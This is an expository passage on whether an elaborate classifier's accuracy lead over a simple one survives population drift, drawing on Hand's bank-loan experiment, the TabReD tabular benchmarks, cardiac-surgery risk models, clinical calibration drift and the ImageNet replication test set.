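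In their other example, the three models start with the same accuracies as in the first but make their errors independently, and the middle model's ten-point lead over the weakest becomes a deficit of about seven points when the population changes. Only one of these two models is right in 46% of cases in the old population and 44% in the new one, but the middle model's share of those cases falls from 61% to 42%. By Mania and Sra's measure, this change in population is no larger than the one between ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and a later test set built to replicate it. The errors of real image classifiers overlap much more than independent errors would, which helps to explain why the classifiers' rankings have been fairly stable on new photographs.

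### New cases and changed relations

Once a bank has built A and B, an applicant's measurements alone determine whether they disagree about that applicant. If the relation between measurements and classes changes, which is often called concept drift, but the mix of applicants does not, P(D) stays the same and only q can change. For example, applicants with a certain income and debt might begin to default more often. The classifiers would still disagree about the same 6% of applicants, but A might now be right about fewer of them.

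A change in the mix of applicants, known as covariate shift, can alter both P(D) and q. Suppose that 400 of the 600 disagreements concern salaried applicants, of whom A classifies 260 correctly, and 200 concern self-employed applicants, of whom it classifies 80 correctly. Next year, 200 disagreements concern salaried applicants and 400 concern self-employed applicants, while A's success rate in each group stays the same. A is now right on 130 salaried and 160 self-employed applicants, or 290 of the 600, so its lead of 0.8 points becomes a deficit of 0.2. The bank can measure P(D) on this month's applicants by running both classifiers, but it can't measure q until the loans end.

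A change in the share of defaulters usually alters both the mix and the relation. In the earlier example of unequal costs, the tree misclassified 75 of 200 defaulters and 15 of 800 good customers, while the linear rule misclassified 60 defaulters and 40 good customers. If the error rates within each class stay the same while the share of defaulters rises from 20%, the tree's one-point lead disappears at about 29%.

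In Japanese credit records, Holte found that either C4.5's full tree or a one-level tree could have the lower expected cost, depending on the class ratio and the costs of mistakes. A change in these conditions could therefore reverse the trees' ranking. He plotted both trees' expected costs across the full range of conditions so that he could compare them without knowing which would apply. He accepted that nobody yet knew how to deal with shifts within a class, which can change the error rates held fixed in such a plot.

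Which kind of change is more common depends on the data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) notes that changes in mix are prevalent in computer vision, because people label images consistently. Changed relations are prevalent in tables of records, which often omit variables that affect the outcome. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined five tabular data sets with 86,000 model configurations and found that changed relations were the most common kind. So in tables like a bank's, a lead may be at risk even if the applicants look the same as before.

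*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) presents a way to attribute a model's drop in performance to three sources: more of the harder cases already familiar from training, a changed relation between features and outcomes, and cases that were rare or absent in training. Breaking down one classifier's drop does not show what happened to its lead over another. An analyst would have to break down the difference in performance between the two classifiers in the same way.

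A relation can also weaken without reversing. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out that later data can be intrinsically harder because the classes overlap more, so a fall in accuracy need not mean that a model has failed to keep up. Suppose this happens in D and every applicant's probability of default moves halfway towards 50%. Then q also moves halfway, from 56.7% to 53.3%, and A's lead halves to 0.4 points. Weakening of this kind shrinks any lead, including a simple classifier's lead over an elaborate one, but cannot reverse it.

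### Whether fine structure fades first

Hand expects an elaborate classifier to lose more accuracy than a simple one when conditions change, based on his premise that the fine structure of a population persists less well than the coarse structure. His main reason resembles the usual account of overfitting. Elaborate classifiers, almost by definition, model small peculiarities of the population the training data came from, and some of those will be absent from the next population.

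Part of A's success on D may come from patterns that recur and part from patterns peculiar to the training population. A learns both, because the training data give no way to tell them apart. A linear rule has fewer ways to use the peculiar patterns, so it loses less accuracy when they disappear. If that is right, q should fall on average, rather than being as likely to rise as to fall.

Hand also quotes the statistician Hoadley's warning that a variable and its relationships may change, "so don't make any variable dominant". Hoadley is advising people to spread the weight over many variables, which is different from keeping the classifier simple. An average of several hundred trees may follow this advice well, while a rule based on a single variable doesn't follow it at all.

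Credit scorers act on a version of Hand's premise. According to Gayler, they generally add a combination of measurements only if they already believe it reflects a stable mechanism. They leave out, or limit the influence of, any combination that an automatic search finds but nobody can explain. He also suggests fitting a linear rule first and then building a tree to predict what the linear rule gets wrong, so that the more stable method makes most of the prediction. This limits the damage only if the tree's corrections change few decisions. P(D) is then small, and the combined classifier's accuracy can be at most P(D) below the linear rule's.

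Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, report results that seem to support the premise. They trained networks to identify the sex of students in 37,921 American high-school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013, and tested each network on years after its training period. Convolutional networks, which look for local patterns wherever they appear in an image, were about 92.8% accurate on the training period and lost almost 14 percentage points on later years. A small network without this design started at 69.3% and lost 7.1 points. The convolutional networks' lead shrank from about 23 points to 17, and at the longest time gaps the accuracy curves crossed. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the convolutional networks relied on precise details specific to their training period.

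The shrinkage has a less interesting explanation. With two roughly balanced classes, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. The convolutional networks kept about 68% of their advantage over guessing, and the small network kept about 64%. A general weakening of the relation between appearance and sex would explain why the gap narrowed on average, even if fine details were no more fragile than coarse ones. It would not explain why the curves crossed, but all the networks were close to guessing by the time they did. When Holzinger and Colletti had networks sort scientific abstracts by subject, the different designs started within about a point of one another and declined by similar amounts.

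The premise can also give the wrong prediction, because the cases that A handles better may become more common. If disagreements rise from 6% to 12% of cases and q stays at 56.7%, A's lead doubles to 1.6 percentage points. For instance, a tree that treats heavily indebted applicants differently from others could become more useful in a recession that produces more of them.

At one Chinese online lender, a machine-learning model's lead over a simpler model grew when conditions worsened. Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?*, used about 344,000 loans made between May and September 2017 to compare the lender's machine-learning score with a logistic regression on the variables behind that score. At first the two ranked borrowers by risk about equally well. In November 2017 China's central bank announced draft rules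 that restricted such lenders' funding, and defaults rose as borrowers could no longer renew their loans. Both models then ranked borrowers less accurately, but the machine-learning score lost less accuracy than the regression.

The comparison was uneven, as Gambacorta and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the regression to the same loans on which they judged it, which favoured the regression, but the lender had trained its score on more data. When they fitted the regression to customers from 2015 and 2016 instead, the score led even before the shock, and its lead still widened afterwards. They suggest that machine learning captured non-linear relationships that mattered more under stress. Because they measured ranking instead of errors, their results do not show whether the two methods disagreed more often or the score was right in more of their disagreements.

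The premise can also fail when a simple rule depends on a strong measurement whose meaning changes. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) fitted a logistic regression to American subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2000. The model used a few standard facts, such as the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and the interest rate. It predicted that about 6% of the loans issued in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did.

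Rajan and colleagues trace much of the failure to lenders' behaviour. As lenders sold more of their loans to investors, they had less reason to collect information that investors could not verify, such as how secure a borrower's job seemed. They stopped screening out some of the riskier borrowers, so borrowers with a given credit score became more likely to default. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and for loans that were large relative to the home's value, where the missing information had mattered most. Falling house prices do not explain the errors for loans made in 2004, because prices had not yet fallen when those loans were two years old.

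The credit score was among the coarsest and best-established measurements in lending, but its relation to default did not last. Rajan and colleagues did not test a complex classifier, and one that used the same information might have failed just as badly.

Elaborate classifiers can depend on such features as well. In experiments on artificial data, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) found that networks relied only on the simplest feature available and ignored complex ones that predicted the class equally well. In a photograph, the simple feature might be the background and the complex one the shape of the object. A classifier that learned the background and ignored the shape fails if the backgrounds change. The simplicity of a pattern and its stability are separate properties, and Hand's premise requires them to go together more often than not.

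### How closely to fit

Friedman objected that a modern method need not fit fine structure. Almost every modern method has a setting for regularization, which limits how closely the model fits its training data. At one extreme, the model makes the same prediction for everyone, and at the other it fits the smallest details. An analyst who expects the population to change can choose a setting closer to the first extreme. Older methods offer less control and sometimes regularize too little. Ordinary linear discriminant analysis, for example, fails completely in chemistry and bioinformatics, where there may be many more measurements than cases.

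Hand agreed, and also accepted that there is no particular reason to think the amount of regularization built into an older method is right. But he replied that analysts often cannot tell how much they need, and when they can't, he saw no reason to expect the heavily regularized modern method to do better than the old one. This only partly answers Friedman, because if nobody knows the right amount, the simple method's fixed amount is also a guess, and Hand's argument gives no reason to prefer it.

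Later theory supports Hand's point that it is hard to choose a model when conditions change. In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021), the model setting that minimizes error on the training population generally differs from the one that minimizes error on the changed population. An analyst who has seen only the training population cannot calculate the second setting.

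Even the advice to regularize more can be wrong. Ridge regression normally uses a penalty to pull the weights on the measurements towards zero. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) proved that the best penalty can be negative, pushing the weights away from zero, after a change in the mix of cases or in the relation between the measurements and the outcome. The result is for predicting numbers, not classes, but it undermines the general assumption that a more cautious fit is safer when conditions change.

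A cautious method can also lose more accuracy than it saves. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compares methods for clinical prediction over several years. In one test, a very conservative method called Maximin deteriorated least over eight years, by 1.77%, but it started with the poorest worst-case performance. Its weights were the most stable from year to year, but they were also uniformly small, so it made little use of measurements that predicted the outcome. The default rule is the extreme case, because it uses no measurements and its predictions never change. Stable performance is therefore weak evidence for a classifier unless the performance is also high.

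The same paper's method, ADAPT, designed for changing populations, deteriorated least over two years. This result fits Hand's reply to Stine, in which he called his position a "Catch-22", since a model built for a particular change can always beat the simple classifier in that example.

A fair test of Hand's claim would require analysts to choose their methods before anyone knew what would change. A model designed after seeing the change would not count, because a bank could not have used it in time. Hand accepted that methods exist for most of the problems he described, such as Kalman filters, which can update a model as new data arrive, but he asked how often people use these methods. His claim is therefore partly about analysts' habits, and it would weaken if tools for handling drift became standard.

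### Lending, science and engineering

Friedman gave two reasons why Hand's argument may be weaker in science and engineering than in lending. The systems studied in those fields follow more stable laws, and the boundaries between classes are often complex and far from linear. If both points are right, elaborate classifiers have larger leads there and keep them longer.

One reason for the difference is that people react to classifiers. Stine notes that when a company changes its behaviour because of a model, its competitors respond. He had helped a company build a classifier to identify the job applicants most likely to succeed. They had to wait two years to learn which employees did well, and by then the economy and the applicants had changed. The company had also rearranged its application form to emphasize the questions that mattered most in the model, so the answers probably no longer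 measured the same things. The model disappointed, but Stine doubted that any model would have worked well, in which case a simpler one would not have helped the company.

The division between fields is only a rough guide. The Chinese loans and the American mortgages both come from consumer finance, but an elaborate model gained on a simple one with the loans, while a simple model failed with the mortgages. Each application has to be judged by which relations are likely to change and which classifier depends on them.

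### Uncertain leads and shrinking leads

Hand's two conclusions, that the lead is uncertain and that it will probably shrink, have different consequences for the choice of a classifier.

Suppose again that A is right on 56.7% of the disagreements, which make up 6% of cases, but that changing conditions are equally likely to raise or lower this share, q, by ten percentage points. If q rises, A leads by 2.0 points, and if it falls, A trails by 0.4. The test result is now a poor guide to what will happen, but A's average lead over the two possibilities is still 0.8 points. If A costs no more than B to build and run, a bank that wants to minimize its expected number of errors should choose A. A bank that particularly fears a bad year might choose B, but only if A's results were also less predictable than B's.

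A shrinking lead alone does not justify choosing B either. If the lead halves, A is still ahead by 0.4 points. B, the simple classifier, makes fewer errors on average only if the expected q falls below 50% on the cases where the two disagree. Hand's premise makes such a fall more likely but does not guarantee it, because losing the advantage that came from peculiarities of the training population might only bring the two classifiers level.

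Even if the lead only shrinks, the linear rule can become the better choice when the elaborate classifier costs more. On 10,000 applicants, a lead of 0.8 points prevents 80 errors. If each error costs the bank £500, the lead is worth £40,000, which justifies spending an extra £30,000 on the elaborate classifier. If the bank expects the lead to halve, the lead is worth only £20,000, and the linear rule is the better choice even though it makes more errors.

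Some drawbacks of complex classifiers are hard to express in money. Hand notes that the law may require credit-scoring classifiers to be interpretable. He also doubts the value to a lender of a tool that takes years of practice to use well. He endorses Gayler's suggestion that researchers compare how much effort each method needs to reach a given performance. These drawbacks would count in favour of a simple classifier even if the population never changed.

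## Population drift and tests on later data

Whether an elaborate classifier is worth the extra effort depends on how much of its advantage in testing lasts through years of use. Hand notes that in consumer lending, prices, products, competitors and the economy all change, as do the marketing campaigns that influence who applies. Researchers can measure the effect of this population drift directly by training two classifiers on early cases and tracking the accuracy of both on later ones. Hand did this with one tree and one linear rule, and other researchers have since run similar tests with many more methods.

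### The bank-loan experiment

Hand studied 92,258 bank customers who had each taken out a 24-month unsecured personal loan between January 1993 and November 1997. The data included 17 measurements on each customer, and 8.86% of the customers turned out to be bad risks. Hand first tracked a single classifier, built on data from just before the period. Its error rate rose over time, and because its weights never changed, the rise must have come from changes in the customers.

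He then compared linear discriminant analysis with a tree. He trained both on the 2,500 odd-numbered customers up to 4,999 and tested both on the even-numbered customers up to 60,000. The test customers among the first 5,000 borrowed during the same months as the training customers, as in an ordinary random split. The remaining test customers all borrowed later than every training customer.

Because so few customers were bad, Hand weighted the mistakes instead of simply counting them. Let π_b and π_g be the shares of bad and good customers, and c_b and c_g the costs of misclassifying one of each. He set

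c_b / c_g = π_g / π_b.

With the shares above, misclassifying a bad customer costs 0.9114/0.0886, or about ten times as much as misclassifying a good one. If a classifier gets a share e_b of the bad customers and e_g of the good ones wrong, its average cost is

π_b c_b e_b + π_g c_g e_g.

Since π_b c_b = π_g c_g, this cost is proportional to e_b + e_g. Accepting everyone then has the same cost as declining everyone, and a classifier can do better only by separating the classes. The ratio is a convention rather than an estimate of the bank's losses, and the tree's lead might have been larger or smaller with other costs.

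The tree had the lower cost at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The bank could not have used the tree for most of that period, because it can confirm a good customer only when the 24 months are over. After one year, the only customers with known classes would be those who had already defaulted. Hand notes that survival analysis can handle unfinished loans, but for an unbiased sample of completed loans the bank must wait until two years after the 5,000th customer.

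The bank made about 1,560 loans a month on average over the 59 months. At that rate, another 37,500 customers would have borrowed during the two-year wait, so the bank would have started using the classifier at about the 42,500th customer. Hand says this would have happened at around the 40,000th, when the tree's lead was fading, so the bank could not have built the tree until after the period in which it did best.

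Hand concludes that the linear rule had captured most of the separation between the classes, and that the subtleties the tree added became less relevant as the population drifted. The experiment is weak support for such a general claim because it involves only one data set and one tree. If bad customers were as common among the early borrowers as in the whole data set, the tree had only about 220 of them to learn from, and a tree trained on more might have found patterns that held up longer. Hand also smoothed the curves and drew no intervals around them, so it is unclear how much of the narrowing was due to chance.

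The curves stop at the 60,000th customer, so they leave out some 32,000 later loans and cover only about a year of possible use. Within that year, the tree's lead shrinks, but the curves do not show it reversing. A bank that had chosen the tree might have gained little from the extra complexity, but Hand does not show that the tree's mistakes would have cost more than the linear rule's. The curves also do not show whether the lead shrank because the two classifiers disagreed less often or because the tree was right in fewer of their disagreements.

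### Old data in new models

The wait in Hand's example is not unusually long. Gayler explains that a lender typically allows at least a year for enough loans to default. It also needs time to collect enough applications, covering all seasons, and then to prepare the data, build the model and install it. When the lender starts using the model, the oldest data are commonly three years old. The model may then stay in use for another three years, and sometimes for more than five. By the end of a three-year run, the lender is using it to score people who apply six years after the earliest borrowers in its training data.

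Hand writes that lenders update their classifiers every few months, much more often than Gayler suggests. Frequent updates shorten the time each version is in use, but not the wait for loan outcomes. With 24-month loans, even a new version is trained on customers who borrowed at least two years earlier. Lenders therefore start using it at roughly the stage when the tree's advantage was shrinking in Hand's experiment.

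The data can also change when the applicants do not. Gayler warns that lenders may alter their systems and procedures at any time, which abruptly changes the recorded data. He thinks much of a credit scorer's value lies in anticipating such changes and building models that are relatively insensitive to them.

Gayler says Hand's tree fits better than the linear rule but degrades faster and may eventually become worse. His remedy is the hybrid described earlier, in which a tree corrects a linear model. Suppose the linear model predicts a 10% risk of default for people with high debts and recent missed payments, but 18% of them defaulted in the training data, leaving a residual of eight percentage points. A tree trained on the residuals can pick out this group and add eight points to its predicted risk. If the pattern later disappears, the predictions for this group will be eight points too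 high, but the predictions that the tree didn't change will be unaffected.

Gayler says the hybrid "puts a bound on deterioration", but that does not help if the linear part fails. Gayler gives no test results for the design. It resembles gradient boosting, a modern method associated with Friedman, which also adds trees to correct the current model's errors. A lender could build a similar hybrid by starting the boosting from a linear model and stopping after a few trees.

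Stine's hiring model passed the usual validation checks but disappointed after a similar two-year wait for outcomes. Stine also retells an example of Hand's in which the model itself changes the population. A lender discovers that customers who drive white cars are poor risks and stops lending to them. When it rebuilds the model several years later, none of its customers drives a white car, so colour no longer appears to matter and the lender has to rediscover the risk. Car colour is a single measurement that any linear rule could use, so this kind of drift can mislead a simple classifier as easily as an elaborate one.

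### Eight industrial data sets

Most public data sets do not allow a test like Hand's. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 data sets used to compare methods for tabular data. They judged that 53 could contain drift, but only 15 had the dates needed for a time-based split, in which the test cases are later than the training cases. They also found 11 data sets with leaks, which give a model information it would not have in use. In one, on bicycle hire, a model can predict demand in one hour from the hours just before and after it if researchers split the hours at random.

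Rubachev and colleagues therefore assembled eight timestamped data sets from industry. Four came from public competitions to predict who would buy home insurance, who would redeem a shop's offer, who would default on a loan and what a Moscow property would sell for. The other four came from a large technology company and covered restaurant cooking times, grocery deliveries, car journeys and air temperature. Three of the eight tasks are classification, and the other five involve predicting a number.

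Rubachev and colleagues tested four models on time-based splits and on random splits of the same size. One was XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees. Two were neural networks, one plain and one that first converts each numerical input into a vector. The fourth was TabR, which looks up similar training cases for each prediction. On six data sets, XGBoost's lead over the neural networks was smaller when the test cases came later than the training cases. They suggest that XGBoost may be less robust to drift, or may have benefited from leaks in the random splits.

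This result supports Hand's warning that one classifier's lead over another on randomly chosen test cases can overstate its lead in practice. But all four models are complex, so the result cannot show whether a simple model's performance would have dropped less.

Retrieval-based models had beaten strong boosted trees on older benchmarks, but on the new data, with time-based splits, they did no better on average than the plain neural network. One possible reason is that similar past cases are less useful once the population has changed. Another is that the industrial data sets have many noisy and overlapping measurements, which make it harder to find cases that are similar in the ways that matter.

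Rubachev and colleagues ranked the methods on each data set's later cases. The plain linear model came last overall, with an average rank of 8.8 against 2.9 for XGBoost, which beat it on all eight data sets. On the loan data, which are closest to Hand's problem, XGBoost had an area under the curve (a measure of how well a model ranks cases) of 0.867, compared with 0.817 for the linear model. The linear model came closer to XGBoost on the Moscow property prices, where it beat several neural networks and the random forest.

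These results count against the expectation that a simple classifier will often do as well on later cases. They do not show how well the linear model's performance holds up over time, because the team left it out of the comparison of random and time-based splits. It might have trailed by even more on randomly chosen cases. The loan test was also easier than a real lender's task, since the test loans came directly after the earlier loans, with no gap for outcomes to become known.

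On the loan data, the models' errors fell over the test period even though the population was shifting, possibly because the outcomes had become less noisy. Drift does not always make errors rise, although a model trained on newer loans would presumably have done better still. The team also tried two methods intended to make a neural network robust to changed conditions, and neither improved on the plain network. Hand had conceded that a model designed for a particular drift could beat a simple classifier, but methods designed for drift in general do not necessarily help.

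### Training on the newest cases

Some of the elaborate models' trouble with later data came from how TabReD divides the earlier data. Its models train on the oldest cases, and the newest cases before the test period are used for validation, which means choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept the same later test cases but divided the earlier cases at random between training and validation, so the models could learn from some of the newest pre-test cases.

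The random division improved performance by an average of 2.17% across 11 elaborate methods. ModernNCA, a retrieval-based model, improved by 2.53% and matched LightGBM, one of the three boosted-tree programs in the comparison. TabR improved by 2.00% but still ranked low. The random division also made the results less stable, so Cai and Ye devised a split that trains on the newest cases and validates on older ones. This split gave almost the same average gain with much less variation between runs.

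In a narrower experiment, Cai and Ye kept the validation and test cases the same and moved only the training cases closer to the test period. With this newer training data, three neural methods improved by an average of 1.62%. ModernNCA improved the most of the three, by 2.19%, as one would expect of a retrieval-based model, which relies directly on past cases.

If simple models age more slowly, they should gain less from newer training data. With Cai and Ye's split, the linear model improved by 1.64%, compared with 2.06% for XGBoost and an average of 2.18% for the 11 elaborate methods. That fits Hand's premise, but the gains did not consistently rise with complexity. Three neural networks, including TabM, one of the strongest methods, gained less than the linear model. The gains are also only a rough measure of ageing, because they come partly from better validation. XGBoost still beat the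 linear model on all eight data sets, whichever way Cai and Ye divided the earlier cases.

This remedy helps more when outcomes arrive sooner. A food-delivery company learns the same day how long an order took to cook, so it can train on last week's orders. A bank making 24-month loans cannot train on last month's loans, because it does not yet know which borrowers will repay. However the bank divides the cases it has, its classifier will be at least two years out of date.

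Cai and Ye also gave three models the date of each case. Adding it as a single number, or as separate numbers for the year, month, day and time, made performance slightly worse on average. An encoding of yearly, monthly, weekly and daily cycles improved performance by 0.54%, much less than newer training data did.

### Heart surgery after 2016

Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, tracked the performance of simple and elaborate models trained on the same patients. Their data covered 227,087 adults who had heart surgery in the United Kingdom between January 2012 and March 2019, of whom 2.76% died in hospital. They trained five models on operations up to the end of 2016 and tested them on operations from the following 27 months. The models used the same measurements as EuroSCORE II, an established risk score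 based on logistic regression.

The team scored each model by the geometric mean of five performance measures, including the area under the curve (AUC), calibration and the estimated clinical benefit of acting on the predictions. They then fitted a straight line to each model's monthly scores. The table gives the starting scores and slopes for four of the models. The March 2019 values were calculated from those lines and the corresponding lines for AUC.

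| Model | Starting score | Change per month | Score, March 2019 | Starting AUC | AUC, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.755 | −0.000720 | 0.736 | 0.843 | 0.825 |
| Random forest | 0.753 | −0.000685 | 0.735 | 0.839 | 0.829 |
| Logistic regression | 0.742 | −0.000696 | 0.724 | 0.831 | 0.807 |
| Neural network | 0.741 | −0.000830 | 0.719 | 0.831 | 0.795 |

One of the study's projections confirms that the slopes are monthly. The neural network's clinical benefit starts at 0.9035 and is projected to fall to 0.8808 in January 2030. At a slope of −0.000145, that fall takes about 156 steps, the number of months from January 2017 to January 2030.

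According to the fitted lines, XGBoost starts 0.013 ahead of logistic regression and loses 0.000024 more per month. At those rates, its lead would last about 540 months, or 45 years. The difference in slopes would therefore matter little while a real model is in use, though the 45-year figure is not a forecast. The random forest declines more slowly than logistic regression, so its lead grows. The neural network declines fastest. The four models rank in the same order in March 2019 as at the start.

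From the first quarter of 2017 to the first quarter of 2019, XGBoost's lead over logistic regression fell from 0.0138 to 0.0055, and at that pace the rest would disappear in about 16 months. The neural network was 0.0014 ahead of logistic regression in early 2017 and 0.0053 behind it in early 2019. Hand's argument allows for such a reversal, but his bank data did not show one.

The two calculations differ because performance did not fall steadily. It dropped sharply several times, including around the beginning of 2019, so the second comparison ends in a period of poor performance. Three months also include only about 7,800 operations and, at the study's average mortality, about 210 deaths, so part of the change in XGBoost's lead may be chance. The very small p-values that Dong and colleagues report do not rule this out, because the tests treat 1,000 resamples of the same patients as separate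 observations.

The combined score also hides changes in opposite directions. Logistic regression, the simple model, lost AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk) faster than either tree-based method, and XGBoost's lead in AUC grew from 0.012 to about 0.019. But logistic regression was the only one of the four whose calibration showed no clear decline, and by March 2019 its probabilities were the best calibrated, although the differences were tiny.

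Comparison with EuroSCORE II gives a sense of how much the method matters relative to the training data. Over the whole test period, EuroSCORE II had an AUC of 0.800, a logistic regression fitted to recent British patients had 0.819, and XGBoost had 0.834. Refitting the simple method therefore gained 0.019, and replacing it with an elaborate one gained another 0.015. EuroSCORE II trails by much more on the combined score, but the figures used to calculate that score are suspect. They include an average squared error of 0.186 for EuroSCORE II's predicted probabilities, whereas predicting that every patient would survive would have given about 0.03.

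### Ranking and calibration in other hospitals

Other clinical studies confirm that a model's calibration can worsen over time while its ranking of patients holds steady. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes work by Davis and colleagues on acute kidney injury acquired in hospital. They built models, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, from admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and tracked their performance up to 2012. The models' AUC remained at around 0.75, but all of them, including the simpler ones, increasingly overestimated the risk as the incidence of the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

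The same article gives a more extreme example involving the original EuroSCORE, a simple risk score for heart surgery. In 2001, at the start of a study of operations in Great Britain and Ireland, it predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, about a third higher than the actual 4.1%. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, which was 2.7 times the actual 2.8%.

Comparisons of how well different methods stay calibrated give mixed results. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (Alabi, Akinpeloye and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that tested models of chronic disease at later times or in other places. Many of these studies report the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. In a study of hospital readmissions in Japan, logistic regression kept a slope of about 1 on later patients, while boosted trees and random forests had slopes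 between 0.88 and 0.93. However, the boosted trees had the smallest average squared error.

Other studies in the review favour elaborate methods. For patients with heart failure in intensive care, XGBoost's slope was closer to 1 than logistic regression's. For deaths among dialysis patients, the slopes were 1.149 for XGBoost and 1.567 for logistic regression. These two studies tested models on data from other sources, so they are weaker evidence than the Japanese study about how models age. Alabi and colleagues did not formally assess the studies' risk of bias, and the studies differ too much for a count of which method did better to mean much.

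Poor calibration is often easier to repair than poor ranking. If a model predicts twice the true risk for everyone, a hospital can halve the predictions without changing the order of the patients. An elaborate model that loses calibration in this way keeps its full advantage in ranking. But until someone corrects the predictions, decisions based on a fixed threshold will be worse. A hospital that sends an alert whenever the predicted risk exceeds 10% would send too many.

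Even this repair requires outcomes, which can arrive late. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) studied four clinical systems for 18 to 24 months after a large healthcare organization began using them. Nobody altered the models during that time. One system predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its AUC was 0.80 in validation, 0.79 in the first six months of use and 0.75 afterwards, while its calibration slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86 and then to 0.69. Confirmed outcomes took three to 14 days to arrive for this system and two to eight weeks for one that supported diagnosis. Lenders wait much longer, but even these delays are long enough for a system to assess many patients before anyone can measure a decline.

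The loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients' demographics. In the sepsis system and another for acutely ill patients, recent vital signs and pending laboratory results were among the inputs that increasingly went missing. Gayler warned of a similar problem with lenders' changing systems. Kopanitsa did not compare simple models with elaborate ones, so the study shows that deployment changes performance but not which kind of classifier maintains its performance longer.

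Using fewer measurements may help, because fewer of them can go missing or change their meaning. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review of models that predict kidney injury, suggests that using few measurements and recalibrating locally matter more than complex designs for success in new settings. But one of its examples is a random forest with 20 measurements, which worked moderately well in five Chinese hospitals and improved when researchers refitted it locally. A classifier that uses few measurements can still combine them in complex ways, so this evidence does not particularly support linear rules.

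## Image classifiers on new test sets

Hand's argument is about small gains in accuracy, and the gains on loan and hospital records were mostly small. In image classification, elaborate classifiers have reduced error rates far more, and researchers have tested hundreds of them on new images. The results are the strongest evidence against extending his argument to classification in general.

### A second ImageNet test set

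The main ImageNet benchmark has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers usually report accuracy (100% minus the error rate) on another 50,000 photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether classifiers developed on this benchmark would do as well on new photographs collected in the same way.

They searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied almost all the original test images, and gathered pictures from the period just after the original collection ended. At least ten paid online workers judged whether each of the 208,145 candidates showed its supposed class, and the workers also judged some of the original test images, mixed in with the new ones. For each class, the team chose ten new images whose selection frequencies (the shares of workers who accepted them) matched those of the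 original images. They removed faulty images by hand before running any classifier on the new set.

The team ran 67 classifiers on both sets. The neural networks lost roughly 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, but their ranking hardly changed. The table gives five examples. Fisher vectors predate the success of neural networks on ImageNet, and the networks range from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet (2018).

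| Classifier | Old test set (%) | New test set (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 63.3 | 12.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

A straight line summarizes the networks' results:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 1.07 to 1.19, so a one-point lead on the old images became, on average, a lead of about 1.1 points on the new ones. PNASNet's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2, and its lead over Fisher vectors stayed at about 48.

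The ratio of errors, which Friedman preferred, fell. AlexNet made 2.5 times as many errors as PNASNet on the old images and 2.0 times as many on the new ones. But the number of errors a user avoids by switching to PNASNet depends on its lead in percentage points, which grew.

Hand was right that a small mismatch between the old and new data can change error rates by more than years of research have. PNASNet did only about as well on the new images as VGG-19, a much older network, had done on the old ones. But the mismatch affected the older networks at least as much, so the newer ones stayed ahead.

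### Why accuracy fell

The loss is too large to be due to chance, because a test on 10,000 images measures accuracy to within about one point. Two results suggest that the cause is not overfitting to the old test images, which researchers had used for years to choose settings. Later classifiers came after more rounds of such tuning, so overfitting should have made them lose the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than earlier ones. ResNet-50 also performed about equally well when Recht and colleagues retrained it and tested it on other held-back parts of the original data. They concede that they could not rule out overfitting that lowered every classifier's accuracy by the same amount.

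They blame a subtle shift in the images instead. To test how much selection mattered, they built two more test sets from the same candidates. On the set of images that workers accepted most often, with an average selection frequency of 93%, classifiers scored 2.1 points higher than on the old test set. They scored 3.2 points lower on the set with an average of 85%, and 11.8 points lower on the matched set, which averaged 73%. The labels were correct in all three sets, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points, about as much as among the networks developed after AlexNet.

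The matching itself probably made the new set harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that a few workers' votes give only a rough estimate of an image's selection frequency. Raw search results contain many poor images, and some of these get more votes than they should. An image from the new pool may therefore be harder than an old image with the same measured frequency.

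Such a shift can be almost impossible to detect. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. When they trained networks to tell the old pictures from the new ones, the best network was right 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why the order survived. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

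accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

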